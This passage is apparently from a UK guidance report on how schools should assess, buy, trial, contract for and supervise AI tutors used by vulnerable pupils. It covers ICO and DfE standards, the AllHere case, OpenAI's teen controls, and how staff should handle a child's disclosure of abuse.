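A useful statement of purpose names a problem, the pupils who have it and the result that would count as success. The invented school might write that some pupils get stuck on maths homework in the evening with nobody at home to ask, and that it will judge the tutor by how many of them start handing in finished work. It would also state what the tutor is not for, such as grading or emotional support. "To improve outcomes through AI" is a poor statement because almost any product would fit it, and a paragraph copied from the supplier's brochure is also a poor one.

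Kenney (2026), in *Ministers plan 'ed tech certification scheme'*, reports that a government-funded pilot found schools faced a "persistent challenge" in understanding which products would meet their needs. A written purpose at least gives staff something to compare each product with. It also lets them ask whether a longer homework club would solve the same problem.

The description of the children should cover more than the pupils on the SEND register. In the invented school, the designated safeguarding lead might add 40 pupils, including children in care, young carers and recently bereaved pupils, to the 200 with SEND. The document needs the kinds of vulnerability and rough numbers, not names. It should also mention children who will never use the tutor but whose classmates may write about them in it.

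### Rate the risk

Many organisations score a risk by multiplying its likelihood by its severity, each on a scale of one to five. This works badly for vulnerable children because a rare catastrophe (1 × 5) gets the same score as a near-certain nuisance (5 × 1), and because a school rarely has good figures for likelihood.

A safer method is to take each feature separately and start from the worst harm it could plausibly do to the most vulnerable child who will use it. The rating goes up if the output reaches the child before an adult sees it, or if the harm would be hard to undo. For the invented tutor, the result might look like this:

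| Feature | Worst plausible harm | Does an adult see the output first? | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quizzes with answers that teachers wrote | A wrong mark, easily corrected | No | Low |
| Draft progress reports for staff | A teacher misjudges a pupil and withdraws support | Yes | Medium |
| Open conversation about homework | A pupil discloses abuse or suicidal thoughts and nobody responds | No | High |
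| Memory of earlier personal conversations | A lonely pupil comes to depend on the tutor | No | High |

A school can still buy a tool that has a high risk rating. It can use the rating to decide which features need the most evidence, testing and staff time, and which it might switch off. A single rating for the whole product is a poor sign, since it usually averages the risks of features as different as quizzes and conversations. A rating lowered because "staff will monitor use" is also a poor sign if nobody has named the staff.

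Staff-facing tools need the same treatment. A council's risk-scoring tool for child protection would still rate high, even though a social worker sees the score before the family does, because a wrong score could contribute to an investigation that the family can't opt out of.

### Assess the effects on data and on children's rights

Under the UK GDPR, a controller, such as a school, must complete a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before it processes personal data in a way likely to put people at high risk. An AI tutor that children use directly will almost certainly need one. In the assessment, the school describes the processing, considers whether it is necessary and proportionate, identifies the risks to people and sets out measures to reduce them. If the school cannot reduce a high risk, it must consult the ICO before going ahead.

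A good DPIA shows the path of a pupil's message from the keyboard to the supplier, on to the model developer and back, and who keeps a copy, where and for how long. A poor one is often the supplier's template with only the school's name added. The template itself may be wrong. UKTN (2026) reports that the problems the ICO found at education technology companies included "incomplete data flow mapping" and gaps in the companies' own impact assessments.

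The law requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) to cover risks to people's "rights and freedoms", which is broader than privacy. But staff tend to focus on data protection, since the form is about data. They may record that the supplier encrypts every conversation but miss the possibility that pupils will stop asking teachers for help.

The *Guidance on AI and Children* from UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, covers more than a DPIA does. The third and current version, from December 2025, sets ten requirements for governments and businesses. Some, such as those on privacy, fairness and transparency, overlap with a DPIA. Others concern children's development and well-being, the inclusion of children who might otherwise miss out, and preparing children for a world with AI in it. For an AI tutor, these raise questions that a data protection officer has little reason to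 ask, such as whether a pupil who can get a hint at any moment still learns to work alone, whether a pupil who uses a communication aid can operate the tutor, and whether anyone has asked the pupils what they want from it.

Research supports asking the first question. *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK): Human-Centered AI Safety for Youth* (Saha, Yu and Wang, 2026) reviews 100 studies of children and AI. Some found that children asked for complete answers before trying a problem themselves. In others, pupils asked the AI questions instead of their classmates, and quieter pupils asked their teachers fewer questions than before. The last finding matters for safeguarding as well as learning, because a quiet pupil who stops approaching teachers has fewer chances to tell one that something is wrong.

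The *Children & AI Design Code* comes from 5Rights Foundation, a British charity that campaigns on children's rights online. The charity's evidence to Parliament, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2025), describes the Code as setting nine criteria for developers to consider throughout a product's life. The charity wants AI systems to be, among other things, developmentally appropriate, safe, fair, transparent and accountable.

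The Code adds two things to a typical DPIA. The first is close attention to children's stage of development, since a reply that suits a 16-year-old may mislead an 11-year-old, and children of the same age differ too. The second is coverage of the product's whole life, so the school should reopen its assessment when the supplier adds or retires a feature. Neither the Code nor the UNICEF guidance binds the school, but both are useful as lists of questions for the supplier.

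A good rights assessment leads to changes in the tool or in how staff work with children. The invented school might switch off the tutor's memory, or arrange for a teacher to speak each week to pupils who have stopped asking questions in class. An assessment is poor if it only lists the articles of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child with "no impact" beside each.

### Demand evidence from the supplier

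A school shouldn't rely on a supplier's statement that it complies with data protection law. The ICO's *Edtech examined* (2026) reports on the regulator's 2024 and 2025 audits of 28 education technology companies whose products are widely used in British schools. Turner's *ICO Finds Widespread Failings in How Edtech Firms Handle Children’s Data* says that almost 70% of them had failed to recognise when they became controllers of children's information. Some had reused pupils' data for product development, analytics and AI without fully recognising the legal responsibilities this gave them. Schools Week reports that about 70% either failed to document data breaches or followed incorrect processes for handling them.

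The law firm Freeths notes that the ICO found some companies had added AI functions without safeguards, and others had released new features already switched on. A school that completes its impact assessment in September could therefore be using a product with different features by November. Another law firm, Mills & Reeve, says the ICO wants suppliers to turn off non-core functions by default.

The ICO made 596 recommendations, about 21 per company, and the companies accepted 98% of them. Government Technology's *ICO warns edtech providers over data protection* reports that the audits were voluntary and that the ICO received no evidence that the failings had harmed children. The ICO did not name the companies, so a school cannot look up its supplier, but it can ask the supplier whether it was audited and, if so, to see the recommendations. Burges Salmon points out that the audits took place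 before the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 came into force, so they did not test companies against its new protections for children.

Beyond data protection, the school should ask for:

- dated test results for the version it will actually use, on the current model
- results for messages written the way its own pupils write, including pupils with SEND
- the share of worrying messages that the tool missed, as well as the share it caught
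- the name of every company that receives pupils' messages
- incidents and complaints at other schools, and what the supplier changed afterwards

A good reply includes sample sizes and failures. A supplier that reports no failures has probably not looked hard enough. Poor replies consist of testimonials, a link to the model developer's general safety report, or the claim that the product "uses industry-leading safeguards".

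Missed messages deserve particular attention. Saha and colleagues cite a 2025 study of automated moderation systems in which even the best system missed about a third of risky interactions between young people and generative AI. Their own review found that most safeguards in the literature were only proposals. Researchers had built few and evaluated fewer, and the evaluations often measured technical performance instead of whether children were safer. Few suppliers will be able to show that their alerts have protected anyone, and a supplier that admits this is more credible than one that claims to have prevented harm but can't explain how it knows.

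The review covered only eight computing research venues, and 71 of its 100 studies came from a single conference, so it would miss safeguards that doctors or social workers tested and published elsewhere. Another limitation is that the first author did most of the screening and coding.

The school should also ask which version of the product safety standards the supplier used. The Department for Education updated them on 19 January 2026. Davies (2026) reports in *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations* that the new sections cover cognitive development, emotional and social development, mental health and manipulation. Davies suspected that many tools in schools would not yet meet the new expectations. A supplier whose test report dates from 2025 cannot have tested against them.

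Schools can make some checks without the supplier's help. A school technician can use the tools built into any browser to see which outside companies a web page contacts. 5Rights Foundation cites an audit by its research centre at the London School of Economics, which examined five AI products used in UK schools. The audit found that one of them, MagicSchool AI, enabled tracking cookies for advertisers of pornography sites, for users as young as 12.

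All this takes time that many schools don't have. Jen Persson, who runs the campaign group Defend Digital Me, told Schools Week that many schools "lack the capacity to do the necessary due diligence". A group of schools can share the work, and the government now proposes to do part of it for them.

### What a certificate would add

On 10 November 2026 the Department for Education began consulting on a certification scheme for education technology. Lucas (2026), in *Ed tech certification scheme*, reports that the Department would run the scheme itself and focus on whether products meet safety requirements. Participation would be voluntary at first, but ministers may make it a legal requirement if too few companies take part. The scheme would cover filtering tools and management information systems, the software in which schools keep pupil records. It would also cover AI tutors and platforms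 for pupils with SEND, according to Tes' *DfE sets out edtech safety standards* (2026). Companies would have to design products to "minimise the risk of emotional or developmental harm to children".

The government separately plans a statutory code on children's personal information in digital education systems, which will draw on the ICO's audits. Until either exists, schools have the current standards and their own checks.

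A certificate could save thousands of schools from asking the same questions. It could also strengthen a school's position, since a supplier has a reason to fix problems quickly if losing its certificate would mean losing sales. Its value depends on what the certifier does. The EDDS Institute, in evidence to Parliament, argues that existing certification schemes rely heavily on vendors' documents, with little independent checking of how systems behave. If the Department's scheme works in the same way, a certificate will mostly show that a supplier writes good policies. The Department is also promoting AI tutoring in schools, so it would be certifying products that its own programme needs, which is a reason to publish the test results along with the certificates.

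Even thorough testing would show little about how well a tool works for one school's pupils. Suppose, to take invented figures, that a certifier sends an AI tutor test messages, 20% of which imitate pupils with SEND. If the tutor fails on one in ten of the SEND messages and handles all the others properly, it still scores 98%. In a special school, it would fail on 10% of messages, five times the overall rate in the test. The school would learn about this problem from the certificate only if it reported results for each group.

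A certificate also applies to a particular version and settings on a particular date. It can't show whether the invented school has entered the right contact for alerts, whether someone reads them, or whether its pupils use slang that the tutor misreads. The UK Safer Internet Centre, which runs an accreditation scheme for school internet filters, likewise says that accreditation "is not a guarantee" and that schools still need to test and review what they use (statement reproduced in Powell, *School Issued Devices Should Not Rely on Filtering Alone*).

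### Trial the tool

Adults should try the tutor first. Staff who know the pupils can write messages as those pupils would, with misspellings, slang and hints instead of plain statements, and see what the tutor does. A child who is being hurt at home may write "do i have to do this tonight, its not a good night", and the school needs to know how the tutor replies before a pupil sends something like it. Staff should also try the tutor with screen readers and any other equipment their pupils depend on.

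The school can then try the tool with a small group of pupils, with a teacher in the room, and later with a wider group that includes pupils with SEND. A trial limited to confident volunteers will produce good results that may not hold for anyone else. The school should decide in advance what would stop the trial, such as one missed disclosure, because people find it harder to set that limit once they are attached to a product.

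A trial can reveal common problems but offers little reassurance about rare ones. Suppose that 40 pupils in the invented school each have five conversations a week with the tutor for six weeks, 1,200 in all, and none goes seriously wrong. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent conversations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a *p* of roughly 3/*n*, the usual upper limit when no failures have been seen. In this trial the limit is 3/1,200, or one failure in 400 conversations. If all 1,000 pupils then used the tutor at the same rate, they would have 5,000 conversations a week, and the trial result would be compatible with about 12 serious failures among them. The real uncertainty is greater, because conversations with the same 40 pupils are not independent.

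A good trial report describes what went wrong, what the supplier changed and what remains untested, rather than just stating that 90% of pupils enjoyed using an AI tutor. Schools should also watch for free trials that become paid contracts unless cancelled.

### Agree the contract

A supplier can fail soon after its tool launches. In March 2024, the Los Angeles school district, the second largest in the United States, launched "Ed", a chatbot built by a start-up named AllHere. The contract was worth up to $6 million over five years, and the district had paid about half of it. In June, AllHere put most of its staff on unpaid leave and the district took the chatbot offline. AllHere filed for bankruptcy in August.

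A former AllHere engineer, Chris Whiteley, told the education news site The 74 that the chatbot had put pupils' personal details into prompts that did not need them, shared the prompts with other companies and processed data overseas, against the district's rules. In November 2024 federal prosecutors charged AllHere's founder, Joanna Smith-Griffin, with defrauding investors, alleging that she had told them the company earned about $3.7 million in 2020, when it had earned about $11,000.

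A school should ask a supplier for its accounts and call some of its customers, but it makes more sense to plan for the supplier's failure than to rely on predicting it. If the prosecutors are right, AllHere deceived professional investors who had far more time and money for checking than a school has. Larger companies fail too, as Character.AI's bankruptcy in October 2026 showed.

For human oversight, the most important terms are these:

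| Term | What to agree | How a weak version reads |
|---|---|---|
| Access to logs | Authorised staff can read and export the whole conversation around an alert, and see what the alert displayed and who opened it | "Usage reports are available on request" |
| Model changes | The supplier gives written notice of changes to the model, instructions or safety settings, and shares new test results before pupils use the new version | "We continually improve our services" |
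| Alert delivery | A maximum time from the pupil's message to the alert's arrival, and a warning to the school if alerts stop working | "We send alerts promptly" |
| Suspension | The school can switch off the tool, one feature or one pupil's access by itself, at any hour | "Contact our support desk" |
| Incident cooperation | A named contact, immediate preservation of records, an explanation of the cause by a set date, and notice of similar incidents elsewhere | "We will provide reasonable assistance" |
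| Audit rights | The school may inspect the service or commission tests, and may see independent reports on the supplier and its subcontractors | "Our certificate is proof of compliance" |
| Supplier failure | Regular exports in a format the school can open, early warning of financial trouble, and return or deletion of data by the supplier and the developer | "Data remains available for 30 days after termination" |

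The regular exports in the last row matter more than the promise to return data, because a company that has laid off its staff may have nobody left to return it, whatever the contract says. If a conversation raises a safeguarding concern about a child, staff should copy it into the school's own system the same day rather than wait for the next export.

A supplier also can't reliably promise schools more notice of a model change than the model developer guarantees the supplier. If the developer can replace a model with two weeks' notice, the supplier can't be sure of giving schools a month. The school should ask what notice the supplier's contract with the developer guarantees. Urgent safety fixes are a reasonable exception, provided that the supplier reports them and runs the tests afterwards.

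The alert term sets only how quickly an alert arrives. An alert that arrives within a minute at 11 p.m. doesn't help the pupil if nobody is on duty to read it.

A single school has little power to demand these terms, and even councils can struggle to get them. The Digital Futures Commission, a British research project on children's digital lives, called on the Department for Education to develop standard clauses for schools' contracts. A school that can't get a term should treat its absence as a missing safeguard and revisit its risk rating. Without access to whole conversations, for instance, the invented school could still use the tutor's quizzes but couldn't properly supervise open conversation.

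### Approve, restrict or refuse

Someone with the authority to refuse the tool, normally the head teacher or governing body, should make the final decision after hearing from the designated safeguarding lead. Teachers who will use the tool should also have a say; Saha and colleagues list teacher representation in procurement among the safeguards in the literature. The decision record should include the approved features, pupils and hours, the people who will supervise, and a review date. If approval is "subject to monitoring", the record should also state who will monitor and when.

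Approving a tool with restrictions often works better than approving or rejecting it outright, but a school should restrict the tool's features before restricting which children can use it. Barring every pupil with SEND from an AI tutor that helps their classmates could be unlawful discrimination, and would deny help to some of the pupils who need it most. Switching off the tutor's memory for everyone avoids excluding them.

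Some schools may prefer not to use chatbots at all, and ministers have given them mixed signals. In November 2026 the education minister Paul Waugh said that AI chatbots should not be used in schools, in answer to a Conservative question about a "Wild West of AI chatbots" and their potential harm (Tes, *AI chatbots should not be used in schools, says minister*, 2026). Yet the government is also trialling AI tutoring tools. The Department for Education thinks they could benefit up to 450,000 disadvantaged pupils in years 9 and 10 within two years (Kenney, *Talk to us before rolling out AI tools, tutors tell DfE*, 2026).

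These positions are compatible if "chatbots" means general-purpose or companion products and excludes tutors designed for schools. That distinction is reasonable but weak, because a tutor that holds open conversations is technically a chatbot, and a distressed pupil may confide in it whatever its maker calls it. A school should look at what pupils can do with the product, as in the risk rating above.

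The government's case for AI tutors is that wealthier families already buy private tuition and others can't afford it. Human tutors want ministers to consult them before any wider rollout. Their professional body fears that the tools will lack human oversight and put safeguarding at risk. The objection is sound, although tutors have a commercial interest in making it. A human tutor can notice that a pupil has been crying, and has a duty to tell someone. An AI tutor can replace that safeguard only if the school arranges for a person to find out and act, which takes staff time that the price of the software doesn't include.

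Refusing a tool also has risks. New York and Los Angeles have paused AI in their classrooms. EdSurge's *Does an AI Pause Protect Students, or Leave Some Behind?* (2026) reports a survey by Common Sense Media, an American children's media charity, in which more than half of the teenagers whose school had blocked an AI tool went on using it on their own devices, where the school has no alerts or logs. The survey doesn't show whether switching devices harmed them or how many would have used AI at home anyway, so it is a weak argument for buying a tool and a better one for teaching pupils about AI, whatever the school decides. Common Sense Media itself supports a pause for now because, after months of testing leading chatbots with simulated teenage users, its researchers had not found one they considered valuable for children and their learning.

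The case for withholding is strongest for some staff-facing tools. The safeguards collected in Saha and colleagues' review include keeping predictive child-welfare risk models out of live use until they have been independently audited. Families can't decline to be scored, and a wrong score can have consequences that are hard to reverse, so it is fair to require an audit first. The review also lists alternatives that need no prediction, such as support for caseworkers, team-based decisions and resources for families. For generative tools that help children manage their emotions but can't safely handle vulnerable users, it lists the less drastic measure of screening users and supervising them according to age.

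The review found that few safeguards have been evaluated. It doesn't recommend withholding AI tutors, but this finding puts the burden of proof on those who want to deploy a tool, and they need stronger evidence the more vulnerable the children are.

A school should refuse a tool outright if the supplier won't provide evidence for a high-risk feature that the school can't switch off, or if nobody is available to act on alerts while children are using it. The invented school comes close to the second problem because it wanted evening help for pupils but has no trained staff on duty after five o'clock. So it approves the quizzes at all hours, limits open conversation to the school day and switches off the memory. Before allowing open conversation in the evening, it will have to find someone to read the alerts.

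## Choosing who reviews a child-facing assistant

Approving every reply from the invented school's tutor would take about 56 staff hours a day, and teachers couldn't approve them during lessons. At ten seconds a reply, a teacher would need five minutes to approve one reply for each pupil in a class of 30. Each pupil would receive at most 12 replies an hour, and the teacher would have no time to teach.

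Approval would also direct the teacher's attention to the tutor's replies, when the pupil's messages matter more. If a pupil lets slip that someone at home hits them, the tutor's reply may be suitable, and a teacher hurrying through the queue could approve it without taking in what the pupil wrote.

### Four points of review

More practically, the school can approve the tutor's content and settings beforehand, watch sessions live, respond to alerts, or read a sample of conversations afterwards.

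Before launch, staff can decide which subjects the tutor covers, when it is available, whether it remembers earlier conversations and what it shows a pupil in distress. These decisions apply to every pupil at every hour, so if staff turn off romantic role-play, it is still off at 11 p.m. when nobody is watching. But staff can't anticipate everything a pupil will type, and their approval in September doesn't cover a new model that the supplier installs in January. In the invented school, this work might take two days of staff time a year, plus half a day for each new version, which is far less time per conversation than any other form of review.

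Live supervision usually means a teacher with a dashboard of pupils' screens. The teacher can step in at once and can notice things that software doesn't detect, such as a pupil crying while typing "im fine". But someone with 30 conversations open will read very little of each, and won't see anything pupils write at home. The main expense is a second adult in the room, because a teacher who is watching the dashboard isn't teaching. Live supervision is reasonable for the first few weeks or for a small group that already has a teaching assistant, but not for 1,000 pupils all year.

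Alerts can cover every pupil at all hours and reach someone while there is still time to help. The software will miss some slang and hints, and may miss a dependency that builds slowly. The cost depends on how many false alarms the software raises and how many hours a day someone must be ready to respond.

Reading a sample of conversations afterwards catches faults that trigger no alert, such as a tutor that gives away answers, flatters pupils or mistakes an autistic pupil's bluntness for anger. Suppose the invented school's pupils have 5,000 conversations a week and staff read 100 of them, picked at random, which takes five hours at three minutes each. If a fault affects one conversation in 50, the chance that the sample includes at least one example is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. For a fault that affects one conversation in 1,000, it is about 10%. The chance that staff will read a particular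 child's disclosure is 2%, and they may read it days late.

Staff are more likely to find problems if they review long conversations or those of pupils on the safeguarding lead's list, but vulnerable pupils then get less privacy than their classmates. A mostly random sample with a small targeted part is a fair compromise.

A school with little money should start with settings and alerts, which cover everyone. It should still do some sampling, because staff otherwise have no regular way to find out what the alert software misses.

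### Teacher, safeguarding lead, supplier or parent

Each possible reviewer lacks something important:

| Reviewer | Knowledge of the child | Training | Hours | Conflicts of interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Sees the pupil most days, but may not know the family's history | Basic safeguarding training and knowledge of the subject | Lessons, while also teaching | May be the person the pupil is complaining about |
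| Safeguarding lead | Knows of earlier concerns, but may never have met the pupil | The most training in child protection, perhaps little in AI | School hours in term time, with deputies | May want to protect the school's reputation |
| Supplier's staff | Know only what is in the conversation | Varies; can specialise in recognising a crisis | Potentially day and night | Work for a company that loses sales if its product looks unsafe |
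| Parent | Knows the child's habits and moods, but not what the child hides | Usually none | Evenings and weekends | May be the cause of the harm |

Any alert that might be a disclosure should go to the safeguarding lead. A message such as "dont want to go home" means more to someone who knows that two teachers have already reported bruises. Teachers are better placed to watch lessons and to judge from a sample whether the tutor teaches well.

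The hypothetical school first plans for the head of year to read the alerts each morning. That is often enough for a weekly report on how much pupils use the tutor, but far too slow for a disclosure. The school instead sends urgent alerts to the safeguarding lead and a deputy at the same time, and the head of year keeps the weekly report.

Having two recipients also helps when a pupil accuses a member of staff. Under *Keeping children safe in education*, allegations against staff go to the head teacher, and allegations against the head go to the chair of governors. An alert system with one fixed recipient could deliver a complaint to the person it is about, so the school needs a way to send such alerts to someone else.

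The supplier's staff could review alerts at night, when the school cannot, and could remove obvious false alarms. By removing alerts, they would also be deciding which ones reach the school, so the school should have access to the discarded alerts and read some of them. It should also tell pupils that strangers at a company may read their messages, which many pupils won't expect.

Parents can help with sleep, late-night use and a child's general mood, and most schools will want to involve them. For a child in care, the right person may be a foster carer or social worker instead. A school's tool should not send automatic alerts to parents or carers, for reasons explained below. A clinic can also involve its own clinicians, who may already know the child and have the training.

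### What England's standards expect

The Department for Education's January 2026 product standards cover all four points of review but are most useful on settings and alerts.

Products for pupils should log what pupils type and what the product replies. They should alert "local supervisors", whom each school has to identify, when a pupil reaches or tries to reach harmful content, or when a pupil's message suggests a safeguarding problem. If the product blocks something, it should tell the pupil why in language suited to their age.

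Once the supplier has confirmed the safeguarding lead's contact details, the school should be able to update them easily. High-risk alerts go to that contact "within an agreed timescale". The Department doesn't specify the timescale, so a school that hasn't agreed one with its supplier has no deadline to enforce. The Department also doesn't set a deadline for someone to read the alert.

Most of the standards for emotional and social development concern settings that staff can check before launch. An AI tutor should normally avoid a human name, an avatar and phrases such as "I think". It should not invite pupils to discuss personal matters, try to keep them talking when they want to leave, or use lines such as "You can trust me". Short role-play with a teaching purpose, such as practising a conversation in French, is an exception.

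A tutor can follow both the ban on inviting disclosures and the requirement to pass them on. If it asks "who hurt you?", it is conducting an interview it has no training for, and its questions could influence the child's later account. It should accept what the pupil has written, bring in an adult and ask nothing further.

The Department also wants default time limits. The product first suggests a break, then ends the session at a limit the pupil cannot bypass and stays locked until a teacher or administrator resets it. Teachers can override the limit if they record a reason.

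Usage reports should show teachers how long each pupil spends on the product, how often the pupil asks it to do their thinking for them, and how personal the conversations are, without revealing what the pupil wrote. The product should also notify the safeguarding lead of patterns that suggest emotional dependence, such as repeated greetings, reluctance to end sessions or frequent talk about family and feelings. This would catch some of the gradual build-up of dependence that alerts about single messages miss.

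The product should look for signs of mental distress. The Department's list includes mentions of suicide or self-harm, sudden increases in requests for help, phrases such as "no one will help" and spikes in use at night. The response should be tiered, from pointing the pupil to suitable support pages to alerting the safeguarding lead. Replies should always direct the pupil to human help, without endorsing harmful thoughts or treating ordinary sadness as an illness. The supplier should also involve experts in children's mental health and publish its crisis protocol.

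These are sensible expectations, but a few could harm a child in danger at home. The Department names family among the sources of human help, but a stock reply of "talk to your mum or dad" could be dangerous advice for that child. A hard limit could also end the session during a disclosure and lock the pupil out until a teacher is free, perhaps the next morning. The invented school therefore asks its supplier to have the tutor suggest an adult the pupil trusts, without assuming that this is a parent, and to show a helpline and an emergency number on the screen that appears at the limit.

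There is a larger gap when a child is distressed at night, because a product can meet the standard by flagging a spike in use at 2 a.m. to a safeguarding lead who is asleep. *Keeping children safe in education* says the lead or a deputy should be available during school hours in term time, and makes schools responsible for arranging suitable cover for activities outside those hours. A school that offers a conversational tutor in the evening is in effect running such an activity.

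### Chatbots at home

Pupils who use the school's AI tutor often have another chatbot at home. According to Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (24 November 2026), both children and adults are turning to chatbots for companionship.

*When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026), by the Irish online-safety education group Children of the Digital Age, gives more of Ofcom's figures. The regulator surveyed 2,004 UK children aged 8 to 17 and their parents in August and September. Of the children who use the internet, 81% had used a chatbot in the previous six months. Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* gives the 81% figure for ages 11 to 17 instead, and adds that 35% of child users talk to a chatbot daily.

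Among children who used chatbots, 53% did so for schoolwork and 9% for company or someone to talk to. Because children could give several reasons, many of the 9% may also be among the 53%. According to Children of the Digital Age, a child who wants advice may not describe it as company. In the 2025 survey by Internet Matters, 23% of child users had asked a chatbot for advice. The charity also found that 71% of vulnerable children used chatbots, compared with 64% of all the children it surveyed.

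If Ofcom's figures held for the invented school, about 810 of its 1,000 pupils would use chatbots, and about 73 would use them for company. The school's alerts would cover only those conversations that took place on its tutor. None of these surveys measures harm, and a child can enjoy chatting with a fictional character without depending on it. But a homework chatbot has to be able to handle conversations that aren't about homework.

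OpenAI has the best-documented arrangement for reviewing a consumer chatbot. Since September 2025, parents have been able to link their ChatGPT account to their teenager's. According to OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025), if the company's software detects possible self-harm, a small, specially trained team reviews the situation. If the team finds signs of acute distress, it contacts the parent by email, text message and phone notification. OpenAI accepts that this will cause some false alarms, but considers that better than staying silent.

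In July 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* that it would also notify parents if it deactivated a linked account over violent threats or acts of violence. In August it launched ChatGPT for Teens, for users who say they are 13 to 17 or whom its software estimates to be under 18. *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes new notifications about eating disorders, reminders to take a break, and Study Hours, during which the chatbot guides pupils through problems by default. Under OpenAI's rules for under-18s, the chatbot should not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings.

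OpenAI's approach partly resembles England's standards, and goes further by having people review most notifications before they are sent. The main difference is that a school's AI tutor alerts a professional outside the home, while ChatGPT notifies one linked parent or guardian, if there is one.

OpenAI's help page *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* describes other differences. Parents can't read conversations, and a notification contains only a brief description of the concern. OpenAI warns that notifications are not real-time monitoring and may miss some concerns. Quiet Hours, which block access at set times, are off until a parent sets them. Memory is normally on, and OpenAI can normally use the teenager's conversations to improve its models, unless a parent turns these settings off. The teenager can unlink the accounts at any time. The parent then receives a notice, and safety notifications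 stop.

The help page doesn't list abuse at home as a reason for a notification. If a 14-year-old tells ChatGPT that her father hits her, reviewers following the listed rules have no reason to write to her father. That is good, but the rules also don't provide for telling a school or a social worker. In 2025 OpenAI said it was working out when to contact the emergency services, for example if it detected an imminent threat to life and couldn't reach a parent, but most abuse doesn't look like an imminent threat to life in a single conversation.

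OpenAI's announcements don't show how many notifications its reviewers send, how quickly they send them or how many crises they miss. Child-safety experts quoted in *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens* (Bonifacic, 2026) want the company to prove that it can be trusted before such products are given the benefit of the doubt. Their caution is understandable, because OpenAI launched the product while facing "a string of lawsuits" over young people's injuries and deaths (ABC11, *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' experience amid scrutiny over child safety*, 2026).

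Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media called parental controls "a good starting point" in OpenAI's launch announcement, but in the Oman Observer described them as "hard to set up" and "very easy for teens to bypass", and compared them to a Band-Aid. Both views can be right, because the controls help teenagers much more when their parents are attentive and kind.

A school shouldn't treat ChatGPT for Teens as a substitute for its own supervised tool. OpenAI presents it as a tool for learning outside the classroom and offers schools a separate service that they manage.

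### Privacy and protection

Some children confide in a chatbot because it isn't a person. If they learn that the safeguarding lead may see their messages, they may stop confiding or move to an app on their own phone that the school can't see. The school can therefore miss the disclosures its alerts were meant to catch. How often this happens is uncertain, and a school can't count the messages that pupils didn't send.

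Monitoring pupils in secret is a bad solution, though it would avoid this for a while. The ICO's children's code, which the Department for Education cites, says services should tell children clearly if they are tracking or monitoring them. A pupil who found out by being unexpectedly called to an office would have good reason never to trust the school with a secret again, and would probably tell friends.

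It is better to be open with pupils and monitor them less. The invented school tells pupils, on the tutor's first screen and in an assembly, that the tutor will alert the safeguarding lead if someone seems to be in danger. It gives examples and explains who will read the message and what usually happens next. It also says what won't trigger an alert, and points pupils who want to talk privately to the school nurse and Childline, a free and confidential counselling service for children.

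A boy who asks the tutor whether it's normal to be gay hasn't disclosed any harm, but an alert to his form teacher, or worse to his parents, could cause some. The Department's standards reduce this risk because teachers' reports show how personal a pupil's conversations are but not their content. Suppliers should also store as little as monitoring requires and restrict access to authorised staff. A teacher who sees "high personal engagement" beside a pupil's name may still start asking questions, so the school should agree in advance how staff will respond, and a general "how are things?" is often enough.

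According to CDO Magazine, OpenAI's under-18 guidelines for its chatbot put safety before autonomy when there is a risk of harm, and prohibit advice that would help teenagers hide unsafe behaviour from parents or caregivers. The ban makes sense when a teenager is hiding an eating disorder from worried parents. But a child planning to get away from a violent parent may need secrecy to stay safe, and the chatbot would have to distinguish the two cases from a few typed lines.

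Estimating users' ages raises a similar conflict, because the software has to study users' behavior to protect the young ones. Tech Policy Press' *Teen Safety Is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers* asks how teenagers can contest a wrong classification. If the software mistakes a 15-year-old for an adult and no parent has linked an account, the teen settings don't apply and there is no one to notify.

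An alert to a parent can put a child in danger. Even if the notification leaves out the conversation, an abusive parent learns that the child has been talking about self-harm and may guess what else the child has said. Only one parent can link to a teenager's ChatGPT account, and that may be the abusive parent. If the teenager unlinks the account, the parent gets a notice.

For most suicidal teenagers, though, a parent is the person best able to help that night. Never telling parents would fail many more children than it protected. In each case, someone outside the home has to judge whether home is safe before anyone contacts the family. This is the strongest reason to send a school tool's alerts to the safeguarding lead, who can phone a parent within minutes if there is no reason not to. If a parent later asks for the records, data protection law allows the school to withhold information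 about abuse where releasing it would not be in the child's best interests.

### A disclosure late on a Friday

A 12-year-old at the invented school types this in a maths lesson at 3.05 p.m. on a Friday, 15 minutes before the school day ends: "can i stay on here, my stepdad hit me with a belt last nite and hes picking me up". The table shows what should happen next. All the clock times are invented.

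| By when | Who must act | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| 3.05 p.m. | Supplier, through the tutor's design | Stop the maths, tell the pupil that staff will get an alert, suggest speaking to the teacher in the room, and ask for no details |
| 3.07 p.m. | Supplier | Deliver the alert, with the whole conversation, to the safeguarding lead and deputy |
| 3.10 p.m. | Safeguarding lead, or the deputy if the lead hasn't responded | Phone the classroom and ask the teacher to keep the pupil there |
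| 3.15 p.m. | Safeguarding lead or deputy | Speak to the pupil in private, listen, and avoid leading questions or a promise of secrecy |
| 3.25 p.m. | Safeguarding lead or deputy | Phone the council's children's social care service and ask what will happen tonight; call 999 if the pupil is in immediate danger |
| Before going home | Safeguarding lead or deputy | Know where the pupil will sleep, confirm the referral in writing and copy the conversation into the school's own records |
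| Monday, 3.25 p.m. | Council social worker | Acknowledge the referral and decide on the next steps |

Only the Monday deadline follows from a fixed period in national guidance. *Keeping children safe in education* tells schools to refer a child who is suffering or likely to suffer harm "immediately", and expects a social worker to decide on the next steps within one working day. If the school makes the referral on a Friday afternoon, that decision may not come until Monday afternoon, after the pupil has spent three nights at home with the stepfather. The safeguarding lead therefore has to telephone rather than just fill in an online form, and ask specifically about Friday night. If the office has closed, the council's emergency duty team takes the call.

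The lead should not ring the stepfather for his account. Schools normally tell parents about a referral unless doing so would put the child at greater risk, which it could here because the mother might tell him. The lead should ask social care who will speak to her and when. The school has little power to keep a child from a parent for long, but the police can take a child at risk of significant harm into police protection for up to 72 hours, which would cover the weekend if it began on Friday afternoon.

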